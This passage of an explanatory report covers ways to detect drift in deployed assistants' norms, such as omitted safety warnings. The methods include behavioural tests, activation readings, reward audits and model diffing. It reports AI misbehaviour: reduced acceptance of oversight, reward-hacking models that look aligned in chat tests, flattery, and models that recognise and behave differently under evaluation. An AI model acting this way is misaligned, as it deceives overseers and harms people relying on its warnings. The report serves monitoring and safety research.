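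The instrument's precision depends on where a model starts. Qwen with its reasoning on gave the aligned answer to about 95% of self-interest questions, and Kaplan could detect shifts of about 3 points. The assistant in the warning example starts at roughly the same level, giving the warning 95% of the time at release. A test with similar precision would probably miss the first round of drift but detect the total shift of 6.5 points by the third. For Llama and for Qwen with its reasoning off, whose answers varied more, the smallest detectable shift was between 6.5 and 11 points. Halving it would take four times as many questions. A better classifier would help much less, because the existing one accounted for only 2–16% of the variability.

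Kaplan also reports how large a change could remain undetected, and the warning test needs to do the same. Suppose the company collects 140 answers from the release version and 140 from the new one, and both samples have an omission rate of 5%. The margin of error is about 4 points, so the true rate could have risen to 9%. The company can accurately report that the rate rose by no more than 4 points, but not that there was no drift.

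### Averages and default settings can conceal a shift

Kaplan first tried a broader set of questions covering seven dimensions of behaviour. After training on only harmful advice, Qwen's overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but its self-interest score fell by about 18 points and its acceptance of oversight by about 16. He wrote new questions for these two dimensions, because results chosen for being large often shrink when someone repeats the test. The drop in self-interest shrank to 12 points but was still clear.

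An average could hide the missing warnings in the same way. Suppose the company averages seven norms with equal weight, and only the warning norm changes. After ten rounds, omissions have risen by 46 points, but the average has worsened by less than 7. An 8-point gate on the average wouldn't trigger until round twelve, even with the release version as its baseline. By then, the assistant would omit the warning in 66% of relevant answers.

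The model's reasoning setting matters just as much. The table gives the self-interest results behind the earlier finding that Kaplan's model, with reasoning on, looked normal until 90% of its training answers were harmful.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
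| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

Each shift is the change in the share of aligned answers, in percentage points, compared with the same model trained on correct advice. At a dose of 75%, Kaplan could rule out a shift of more than 3 points with reasoning on, but the same weights showed a 30-point shift with reasoning off.

At that dose, just 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before the model had finished, removed about four-fifths of the shift. Meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, also seemed to remove some of it, though this result is less certain. Kaplan suggests that his training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly, and that reasoning gives the model's original safety training more influence over the answer.

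Companies often shorten or switch off reasoning to save time and money. If the company in the warning example tests its assistant with full reasoning but gives sellers a faster version without it, the test may find almost no missing warnings even though sellers get advertisements that lack them. The company should test every setting it offers. Training on user feedback may not produce such a large gap, because users rate the answers they receive. If the assistant reasons before writing those answers, the training may change its behaviour with reasoning as well.

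Kaplan's numbers come from two small models and three kinds of behaviour in chat. He caused the drift by training on example answers, some deliberately harmful, and did not test drift from user feedback or companies' own updates. He also decided himself which answers counted as aligned. His checks should be useful for other models and kinds of training, but the sizes of the shifts and the 90% threshold may not carry over.

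### Readings of internal activations

Some methods look for drift in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, instead of in its answers. Kaplan describes persona vectors, by Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), and later trait monitoring by Nghiem and colleagues (2026). Both find a direction in the activations that separates answers showing a trait from answers that don't, and track how far training moves the model along it.

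To monitor a model's tendency to warn about dangerous faults, engineers could collect advertisements that mention such a fault and similar ones that don't, then run both groups through the release version. The difference between the two groups' average activations gives a direction. If a later version's activations on the same requests have moved along that direction towards the "no warning" side, its tendency to warn may have weakened.

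Kaplan ran Nghiem and colleagues' published code on his own models, with 115 test prompts. Qwen's internal reading for power-seeking, the trait closest to his self-interest questions, rose steadily with the share of harmful data. At 75% harmful data, the reading had moved 71% of the way to that of the fully harmful model, and so had Qwen's answers with reasoning off. Internal readings could therefore have revealed a change that didn't show up in the answers with reasoning on.

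But these readings also respond to harmless changes. Training on correct medical advice did not make the model's answers more self-interested, yet it moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful content added afterwards did. An engineer relying only on the readings might have raised a false alarm. To interpret the readings, the company would need a comparison model trained without the suspect data, as it would for a test of behaviour. Two models trained on the same data with different random starting points could also differ by about 20% of the full shift on some traits.

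Internal readings don't necessarily provide an earlier warning either. Kaplan, Nghiem and colleagues found that their method detected drift at about the point in training when the models' answers became measurably worse. But it distinguished harmful from harmless training almost perfectly, including on kinds of training data the researchers hadn't used to build it.

The company that trains a model can take these readings, and so can anyone who downloads a model with public weights. Outside testers of a closed assistant can't, unless the company gives them access. A direction found in one model is meaningful only for closely related models. If the company builds its next assistant on a new base model, it has to find the direction again and can no longer measure how far the assistant has moved since the old release.

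### Repeated tests of commercial models

Outsiders can ask a commercial assistant the same questions every few months. *ChatLog* (2023) did this more often, asking ChatGPT questions from 21 benchmarks monthly and daily, and aimed to describe changes without explaining them.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the best-known result, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. Half of the numbers in the test were prime, and the June version of GPT-4 labeled almost every number composite, so it scored about 50%. It had also stopped working through the problem step by step as instructed, and its average answer had shrunk from 638 characters to four. The drop was therefore partly due to a change in how the model followed instructions,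 rather than a loss of mathematical skill.

GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions and opinion surveys, and these changes are more closely related to norms. The versions tested are long out of date, but the study showed that a service can change considerably in three months.

The researchers also counted how often two versions gave different answers to the same question. This can reveal changes that don't affect the overall rate. For example, an assistant might start warning about worn tyres and stop warning about brakes while its overall omission rate stays at 5%. But this comparison also needs a null test. If an assistant randomly omits 5% of its warnings, two samples from the same version will disagree on 9.5% of requests, so a 10% disagreement between two versions would be little evidence of a change.

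More recent studies cover more models. Kaplan describes a study by Naser (2026), *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations and their societal implications*, which tracked changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, all with public weights. The study draws on 36,000 individual results from five benchmarks related to trust. The average absolute change between successive generations was well above what the researchers would expect without drift.

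That comparison is necessary because chance alone pushes an average of absolute changes above zero. If two identical models with a true score of 80% each answer 200 questions, their measured scores will differ by about 3 points on average.

In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, however, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) gave short moral scenarios to models on six platforms and found mostly stable moral profiles. This finding can be consistent with evidence of change, since a model can keep its general moral outlook while its scores on particular tests change.

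*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 20-turn conversations with another model, which played a user with signs of mania, an interest in conspiracy theories or similar ideas. Graders counted harmful behaviours, such as flattery and support for delusions, and helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

In October 2025 the researchers tested GPT-5 through OpenAI's API and compared the results with those from mid-August on SpiralBench, an existing benchmark. Both tests used the same 14 opening prompts. In August GPT-5 had shown roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. By October the balance had reversed, although the model's name in the API was the same. According to OpenAI's documentation, that name points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses.

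GPT-4o's results stayed about the same between the two tests, which makes it less likely that a difference in testing caused the reversal. But SpiralBench did the August run itself, the sample was small, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the weights, the system prompt or a safety filter changed. The behaviour also improved. The study shows that a product's behaviour can reverse while its name stays the same, but it isn't evidence of drift caused by user feedback.

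Kirgis and colleagues also found that the same model could behave differently in the ChatGPT app and through the API. GPT-4o suggested outside help about 40 times as often in the app, and its score for harmful behaviour was nearly twice as high through the API. Most outside testers use the API because it is cheap and easy to automate. If they tested the warning through the API, their results might not apply to the assistant that sellers use.

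Single answers can be misleading too. In the app, GPT-4o suggested help most often around the fourth turn and less often after that, while GPT-5 suggested it more often as the conversation went on. Similarly, an assistant might mention the brakes in its first draft of the advertisement but drop the warning after the seller has asked for three revisions, and it would still pass a test of only the first answer.

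### Judges that drift

A person or a model has to decide whether each answer contains a warning. Most large tests use a model for this, and companies update those models too.

Kaplan argues that the judge doesn't need to be more capable than the model it assesses, because if it makes the same mistakes on both versions, they cancel in the comparison. This is broadly right, but the errors cancel only in part. Suppose a judge correctly flags 90% of missing warnings and wrongly flags 2% of answers that do contain one. When the true omission rate rises from 5% to 15%, the measured rate rises from 6.4% to 15.2%. The false alarms mostly cancel, but the missed cases don't, so a 10-point rise is measured as 8.8 points. With a worse judge, the measured rise would be smaller still.

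Changing the judge between the two tests can hide almost all of the drift. Suppose an update makes the judge more lenient, so that it accepts a vague line about regular maintenance as a warning and flags only 40% of missing warnings. The company now measures an omission rate of 7.7% for the new version, up just 1.3 points from the 6.4% it recorded at release, although omissions have tripled.

To avoid this, the company can use a fixed version of the judge and keep all the answers. Kirgis and colleagues specified a dated version of GPT-5 for their automatic grading. If the company has to replace its judge, it can have the new one score the saved answers from release as well. In the example, the lenient judge would give the release version 3.9%, so the company would see that the rate had doubled, but the rise would be less than 4 points and wouldn't trigger an 8-point gate. The company should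 also check each judge against a set of answers that people have already labelled.

A company's own assistant is a particularly poor judge if the company updates it along with the model under test. Training that makes the assistant omit warnings might also make it more likely to accept answers without them.

Human judges disagree and their standards can change, so they aren't a complete solution. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, two research assistants graded the same conversations, and the correlation between their scores for individual behaviours was only 0.41. For harmful advice, it was 0.09. Each agreed more with the automatic judge than with the other assistant. The main results were the same whichever grader the researchers used, so judges who disagree about individual answers can still detect a large shift. For missing warnings, a narrow question such as "Does the answer say that the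 brakes could fail?" should produce more agreement than "Is this advice harmful?"

People who grade answers every month may also get used to answers that lack warnings. The company can check for this by mixing some of the old answers into each new batch. If the graders flagged 50 of those answers at release and now flag only 30, their standards have changed.

### Test questions that leak into training

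A test becomes less useful if its questions, or close copies, get into the training data. This can happen if the company publishes the questions and later collects them from the web along with other text. It can also happen if engineers see that the assistant failed on a request about brakes and write training examples about brakes to correct it. The assistant then learns to give the warning in the cases the company checks, but may still omit it elsewhere.

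Kaplan cites a related result by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who studied a model that had become misaligned after learning to cheat on coding tasks. Further safety training with chat-style prompts made it look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools. Tests that resemble the training can mislead in this way even if no test question has leaked into it.

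A fair comparison needs the same questions for both versions, but each reuse makes the questions more likely to leak. If the company has kept the release version, it can solve this problem by writing new questions and giving them to both models. Outsiders usually can't do this once the company has withdrawn the old version, so they have to rely on saved answers to questions they have already sent to the company's servers.

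Keeping some test questions secret can also reveal whether the others have leaked into training. Suppose the company writes 2,000 requests at release, divides them randomly into two halves, and finds that the assistant omits the warning 5% of the time on both. It tests every new version on one half and keeps the other sealed until round ten. If the assistant then omits the warning 8% of the time on the familiar half and 51% on the sealed half, it has learned the test, and the 51% rate is what matters to buyers.

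### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently on a test it has never seen if the questions don't look like ordinary requests. Kaplan cites research showing that models can often detect when someone is testing them and that larger models are better at it. He also describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently whenever it detected a test.

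Training on user feedback could produce such a difference without any intention to deceive. In real conversations, which are often hurried and full of spelling mistakes, users reward answers that leave out warnings. Test questions are typically neatly written and mention the danger clearly. If training changes how the assistant answers hurried requests more than how it answers neat ones, it will omit warnings more often in real use than in the test. Williams and colleagues used simulated users to show that a model can learn to treat people differently based on subtle clues in the conversation.

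Kaplan checked whether recognising a test had affected the models' behaviour in his study. Two AI judges rated his questions at about 6 out of 7 for how much they resembled a test, but answers to the most test-like self-interest questions drifted no less than answers to the others. Most versions of Qwen mentioned being tested in their written reasoning for 11–15% of questions. The share rose to 75% when he placed 100 harmful medical answers earlier in the conversation, but Qwen's behaviour didn't get any worse. He also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that models' behaviour changed little when the models said they were being tested. Kaplan didn't test whether a model was concealing its behaviour on purpose, and these results don't rule that out.

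The best protection is to test both versions on requests that real people have sent. The company could take a random sample of sellers' requests, remove personal details, and give them to the release version and the current one. That way, a change in what users ask about couldn't be mistaken for a change in the assistant. Somebody would still have to find the requests in which another person is in danger, which can be hard because sellers don't always mention problems such as faulty brakes.

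## How can an unexpected shift be found, and what should happen next?

Even a well-designed test for missing warnings won't detect other changes. The same training might also make the assistant quicker to call a user's absent sister selfish, and counting answers about brakes wouldn't reveal this. A company has several ways to look for changes it hasn't listed, and it can start looking before training begins.

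### Auditing the reward

A reward model's scores show which answers training will favour, so engineers can check for unwanted shifts before the assistant changes. They compare the scores of paired answers to the same request, one with a particular trait and one without it.

OpenAI made such a comparison only after mentions of goblins had spread through ChatGPT's answers. Its engineers used Codex to compare training answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out immediately because it consistently scored answers with the creature words higher. The same audit before training could have prevented the habit, but nobody had a reason to check for those words then.

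Missing warnings are easier to suspect. Engineers could take advertisements that mention a dangerous fault, delete only the warning and score both versions. Using different advertisements that never had a warning would be less reliable, because those might score higher for being shorter or better written.

Suppose the version without the warning scores 0.3 points higher on average, as in the earlier calculation with β at 1, and the gap has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across advertisements. About 22 pairs would be enough to detect the gap 80% of the time. With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.03 points causes the same drift, and detecting it takes about 2,200 pairs. That is still easy, because the reward model does the scoring. The audit should cover the combined reward as well as each signal, since the changes behind GPT-4o's flattery had each looked beneficial on their own.

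Published tools for this kind of audit mostly look for stylistic biases. *BiasReducer* (2026) works with seven traits fixed in advance, based on earlier findings that length, formatting, confidence and agreement can influence reward models. *RewardExplainer* (2026) can examine a reward model without such a list. It explains the model's individual choices, looks for recurring patterns in the explanations, and uses those patterns to write training examples that correct the bias. But its training included collections of known reward-hacking patterns, so it may be better at finding familiar biases than new ones.

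### Tracking what preferred answers have in common

Engineers can also examine the preferences used to train the reward model. At Meta, Nie and colleagues track stylistic features such as length, number of emojis and the use of phrases like "I feel like...". They compare these features in preferred and rejected answers, and in the model's own answers that they keep or discard as training examples. They also measure the features after each stage of training to see where a change began. When stock phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown" became too common, the team removed them from its training examples and prompts, and repetitive phrases in live traffic fell by 60%.

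A company could track moral features in the same way. A first list might cover each kind of norm:

| Norm | Feature to count |
|---|---|
| Warning | The answer mentions a danger to someone other than the user |
| Approval | It endorses something the user did to another person |
| Disclosure | It mentions a fact that the other side of a deal would want to know |
| Refusal | It declines to help, counted separately for harmful and harmless requests |
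| Deference | It asks before doing something that can't be undone |

These descriptions don't indicate whether more of a feature is better. Meta counted a "preachy tone" as a fault, so its measure included a judgment about moralising. A plain count of warnings lets people decide later which warnings were worth having.

In the warning example, 5.7% of preferred answers to relevant requests lack the warning at release, compared with 4.3% of rejected ones. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 4,200 pairs. This is more than the 3,200 answers per version needed to detect the first round of drift, but the company could check the pairs before the round began.

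Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for such features without starting from a list. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks down the difference between two answers into a few recurring features. It learns 32 features for each dataset, and about four apply to a typical pair. A language model describes each feature from five examples, and the researchers discard descriptions that don't fit other pairs. They estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in length constant.

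Some of the results from seven public datasets concern norms. On LMArena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and voters often chose a toxic answer over a justified refusal. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, answers that were optimistic and omitted criticism won 12 points more often. That is close to the preference in the warning example, but Reddit users favoured answers that stressed harms and negative consequences, so a company has to analyse its own users' feedback.

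A reward model could also overgeneralise from a reasonable preference. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability won 34 points less often. Movva and colleagues doubt that the annotators opposed sustainability, since 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Sustainability had little to do with the questions, but a reward model might penalise it even where it matters. Similarly, if sellers reasonably dislike warnings about scratched bumpers, the reward model might also give lower scores to warnings about brakes.

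Engineers can act on these findings by correcting the training data. Movva and colleagues reversed the preferences in 1,000 LMArena pairs where voters had chosen an unsafe answer over a refusal. A reward model trained on the original data chose the right answer in only 8.9% of safety tests, where guessing would have scored 25%. Training on the corrected data raised this to 46.2%, with no loss of performance elsewhere.

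However, the method's features capture only about two-thirds of what an ordinary reward model can predict about people's choices, and they correlate with preferences but may not cause them. The method could also miss rare behaviour. The rarest feature among the main published examples occurs in 4% of pairs, so a warning that matters in one conversation in 1,000 probably wouldn't get its own feature. The company could improve its chances of detecting a change in such warnings by separately analysing conversations about possible harm to others.

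### When measurements disagree

A company may see signs of a problem before it knows what the problem is. Meta compares each new model with the old one by giving both the same prompts and counting how often the reward model scores the new answer higher. Successful versions usually won 50–65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on prompts from users but only 43.7% on prompts from Meta's internal testing. In the live test, engagement breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%.

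Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards answers that the reward model could no longer judge reliably. They now treat a large gap between the two win rates, or an unusually high win rate, as a warning sign. They also set a ceiling of 65%, with 60% as the ideal, though elsewhere their report gives the limit as 70%. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the stricter limit, and engagement rose again. The ceiling is based on one clear failure among eight public versions, so it is a rule of thumb for Meta's product, and other companies would need to find their own.

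The ceiling also applies to each update separately. Suppose eight versions in a row each win 60% of comparisons with their predecessor. If those advantages add up as scores do in the reward model's formula, the last version would win 96% of comparisons with the original.

Measurements can disagree only if they reflect different interests. In the warning example, ratings, return visits and reward model scores all follow the sellers' preferences, so they would all improve as warnings disappeared. A panel of buyers would give the company a measurement that could disagree with these. Expert testers can serve a similar purpose, as some did before the GPT-4o update. OpenAI has since said it needs to be more critical of metrics that conflict with such testing.

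### Asking what has changed

Another approach is to give two versions of a model the same requests and ask an open question about how their answers differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues did this with 1,000 requests from WildChat in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026). A language model described how each pair of answers differed, and software grouped similar descriptions. The language model then turned each group into a claim, such as "one version uses more tables".

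A judge model checked every claim on 500 new requests, measuring frequency and accuracy. Frequency is the share of requests where one version shows the behaviour more than the other. Accuracy is the share of those requests where the version that shows it more is the one named in the claim.

The method found undocumented differences between the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview from September 2025. The preview used more tables and mathematical notation, and a direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. In another test, the researchers compared a small model with a copy trained to give risky financial advice. The method correctly identified that the copy gave harmful advice. This claim had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, so someone who sorted the claims by frequency might have overlooked the most serious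 one.

The comparison did not reveal the trait hidden in a third model, which some of the same researchers had trained for an earlier study to assume that its user was a woman. It revealed only side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers. Few of the requests gave the model a chance to show the assumption, and even then it rarely did. Kempf and colleagues therefore don't consider such methods sufficient on their own for a safety audit.

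The choice of requests would matter just as much for the warning. Suppose the company compares the release version with version ten, which omits the warning from 51% of relevant answers. If one request in 1,000 involves danger to someone else, a general sample of 1,000 would contain about one useful case. If instead every request in the sample involves such a danger and the judge makes no mistakes, the claim "version ten warns less often" would have a frequency of 51% and an accuracy of 95%.

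OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method uses more recent conversations. It removes the old model's answer from a real conversation, has the candidate model write a new one, and searches the results for new kinds of failure. After release, OpenAI can check its predictions against real use. Outsiders don't have these conversations, but OpenAI found that WildChat preserves much of the information about which failures are common and which are rare. Replaying a conversation can't show how users would have reacted to the new answer, so it would miss a warning that disappears only after the seller complains about it.

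Companies can also compare the models' internal activations. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends this comparison to models with different designs, in the hope of finding tendencies that no existing test covers. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have exposed the hidden assumption about women.

### After a discovery

A claim from an open comparison still needs to be checked. Someone should read the answers behind it, and the company should then build a fixed test and run it on both the release version and the current version to measure the change. If the change affects a norm and puts people at risk, there is a case for restoring the old norm during the review.

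Engineers also have to find the cause and check whether the change has spread to other models, the way the goblins spread to GPT-5.5. A company that discovers missing warnings should therefore correct the model in use, search its stored training examples, and test any model still in training.

### What OpenAI promised and what it has published since

In May 2025, after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to treating behaviour problems, including problems with personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if A/B tests looked good or the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' judgment. It also said it would release some updates first to users who volunteered to test them, announce even subtle changes, and explain their known limitations.

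OpenAI has kept at least part of its promise about announcements. Its release notes from January to May 2026 contain five short entries on tone and style. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) quotes Sam Altman on the February one: "Not a huge change, but hopefully you find it a little better." None of the five describes a known limitation of the new style, although two entries from June 2025, on a voice feature and the model o3-pro, do list limitations.

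The entries are also too brief to reveal a shift in norms. In the March 2026 entry, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant gives fewer unnecessary caveats, but not which kinds disappeared or how it decided that they were unnecessary. The notes had the same weakness before the promise, when OpenAI described the flattering April 2025 update as "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". In August 2024, OpenAI had admitted in the notes that it was still researching how to measure and explain such differences. Open comparisons could now supply some of the missing detail.

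Two other entries show how OpenAI handled unintended changes. In June 2025 it withdrew an update to o4-mini within a week because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. The update was meant to improve the length of answers. In January 2026 the company accidentally reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning on its "Extended" setting. It restored the setting 25 days later, and the entry explaining the mistake is dated the day of the repair. Outsiders who tested the model in those weeks needed to know about the change, because Kaplan's experiments showed that less reasoning can change a model's norms as well as its accuracy.

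Outsiders can't tell from release notes whether OpenAI has kept its promise to block launches over behaviour, because the notes list only what it released. Outsiders would need to know which candidate models it held back and why.

### What outsiders would need

Researchers, journalists and road-safety groups could investigate drift themselves if companies published a fuller record.

| Record | What an outsider could do with it |
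|---|---|
| The feedback signals used in training, and their weights | Predict which norms are under pressure and test those first |
| Results at release on a fixed set of tests | Measure the total change since then |
| A dated log of changes to the model, rewards, system prompt and settings | Match a change in behaviour with its possible causes |
| Access to old versions | Put new questions to the old and new versions |

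OpenAI publishes some of this information. Its dated log includes revisions of the Model Spec, which helps outsiders tell a new policy from drift. The company has named some of its reward signals but has not disclosed their weights. OpenAI also removes old versions from ChatGPT quickly. GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025 and was gone by 11 March 2026, when existing conversations moved automatically to newer models. The company had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT that February. According to Neowin's *OpenAI to retire legacy GPT AI models on ChatGPT despite expecting backlash*, OpenAI said that only 0.1% of daily users still chose GPT-4o. Low use is a reasonable argument for removing a product, but researchers may need a version most after other people have stopped using it.

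Storing old models is cheap compared with running them. A model with 70 billion two-byte weights takes up 140 gigabytes. Answering questions with it requires expensive processors, which the company would rather use for paying customers. The company could store one version a month and run it for a few days when an approved researcher asks.

A more serious objection is that some details should stay secret. Publishing exact reward weights would help competitors and might help people who want to manipulate the ratings. Published test questions can end up in training data. But a company could publish its test results and a list of its signals in order of importance, and show the weights and questions only to an auditor who agrees to keep them confidential. The public would then have to trust the auditor, but this requires less trust than relying on the company alone.

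### When the model changes several times a day

A full record is hardest to keep for a product like Composer. Jackson and colleagues at Cursor can release about 1,750 checkpoints a year. If Cursor tested 20 moral features on each checkpoint, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each feature, it would get an average of one false alarm per checkpoint, or about 1,750 a year, which is too many for any team to investigate.

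The company could run the full set of tests once a week instead, always against the release version. That would produce about 52 false alarms a year, and repeating each failed test on new answers would reduce that to about three. But the company could deploy up to 34 checkpoints between tests, so a small automatic test of the most dangerous cases could run on every checkpoint, alongside the test suites that Cursor already uses before deployment.

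The public log doesn't need 1,750 entries either, because most checkpoints come from the same training recipe with new data. The correction that stopped Composer's needless questions would get its own entry because it changed the reward. The checkpoints from an ordinary week could share an entry, with that week's test results attached.
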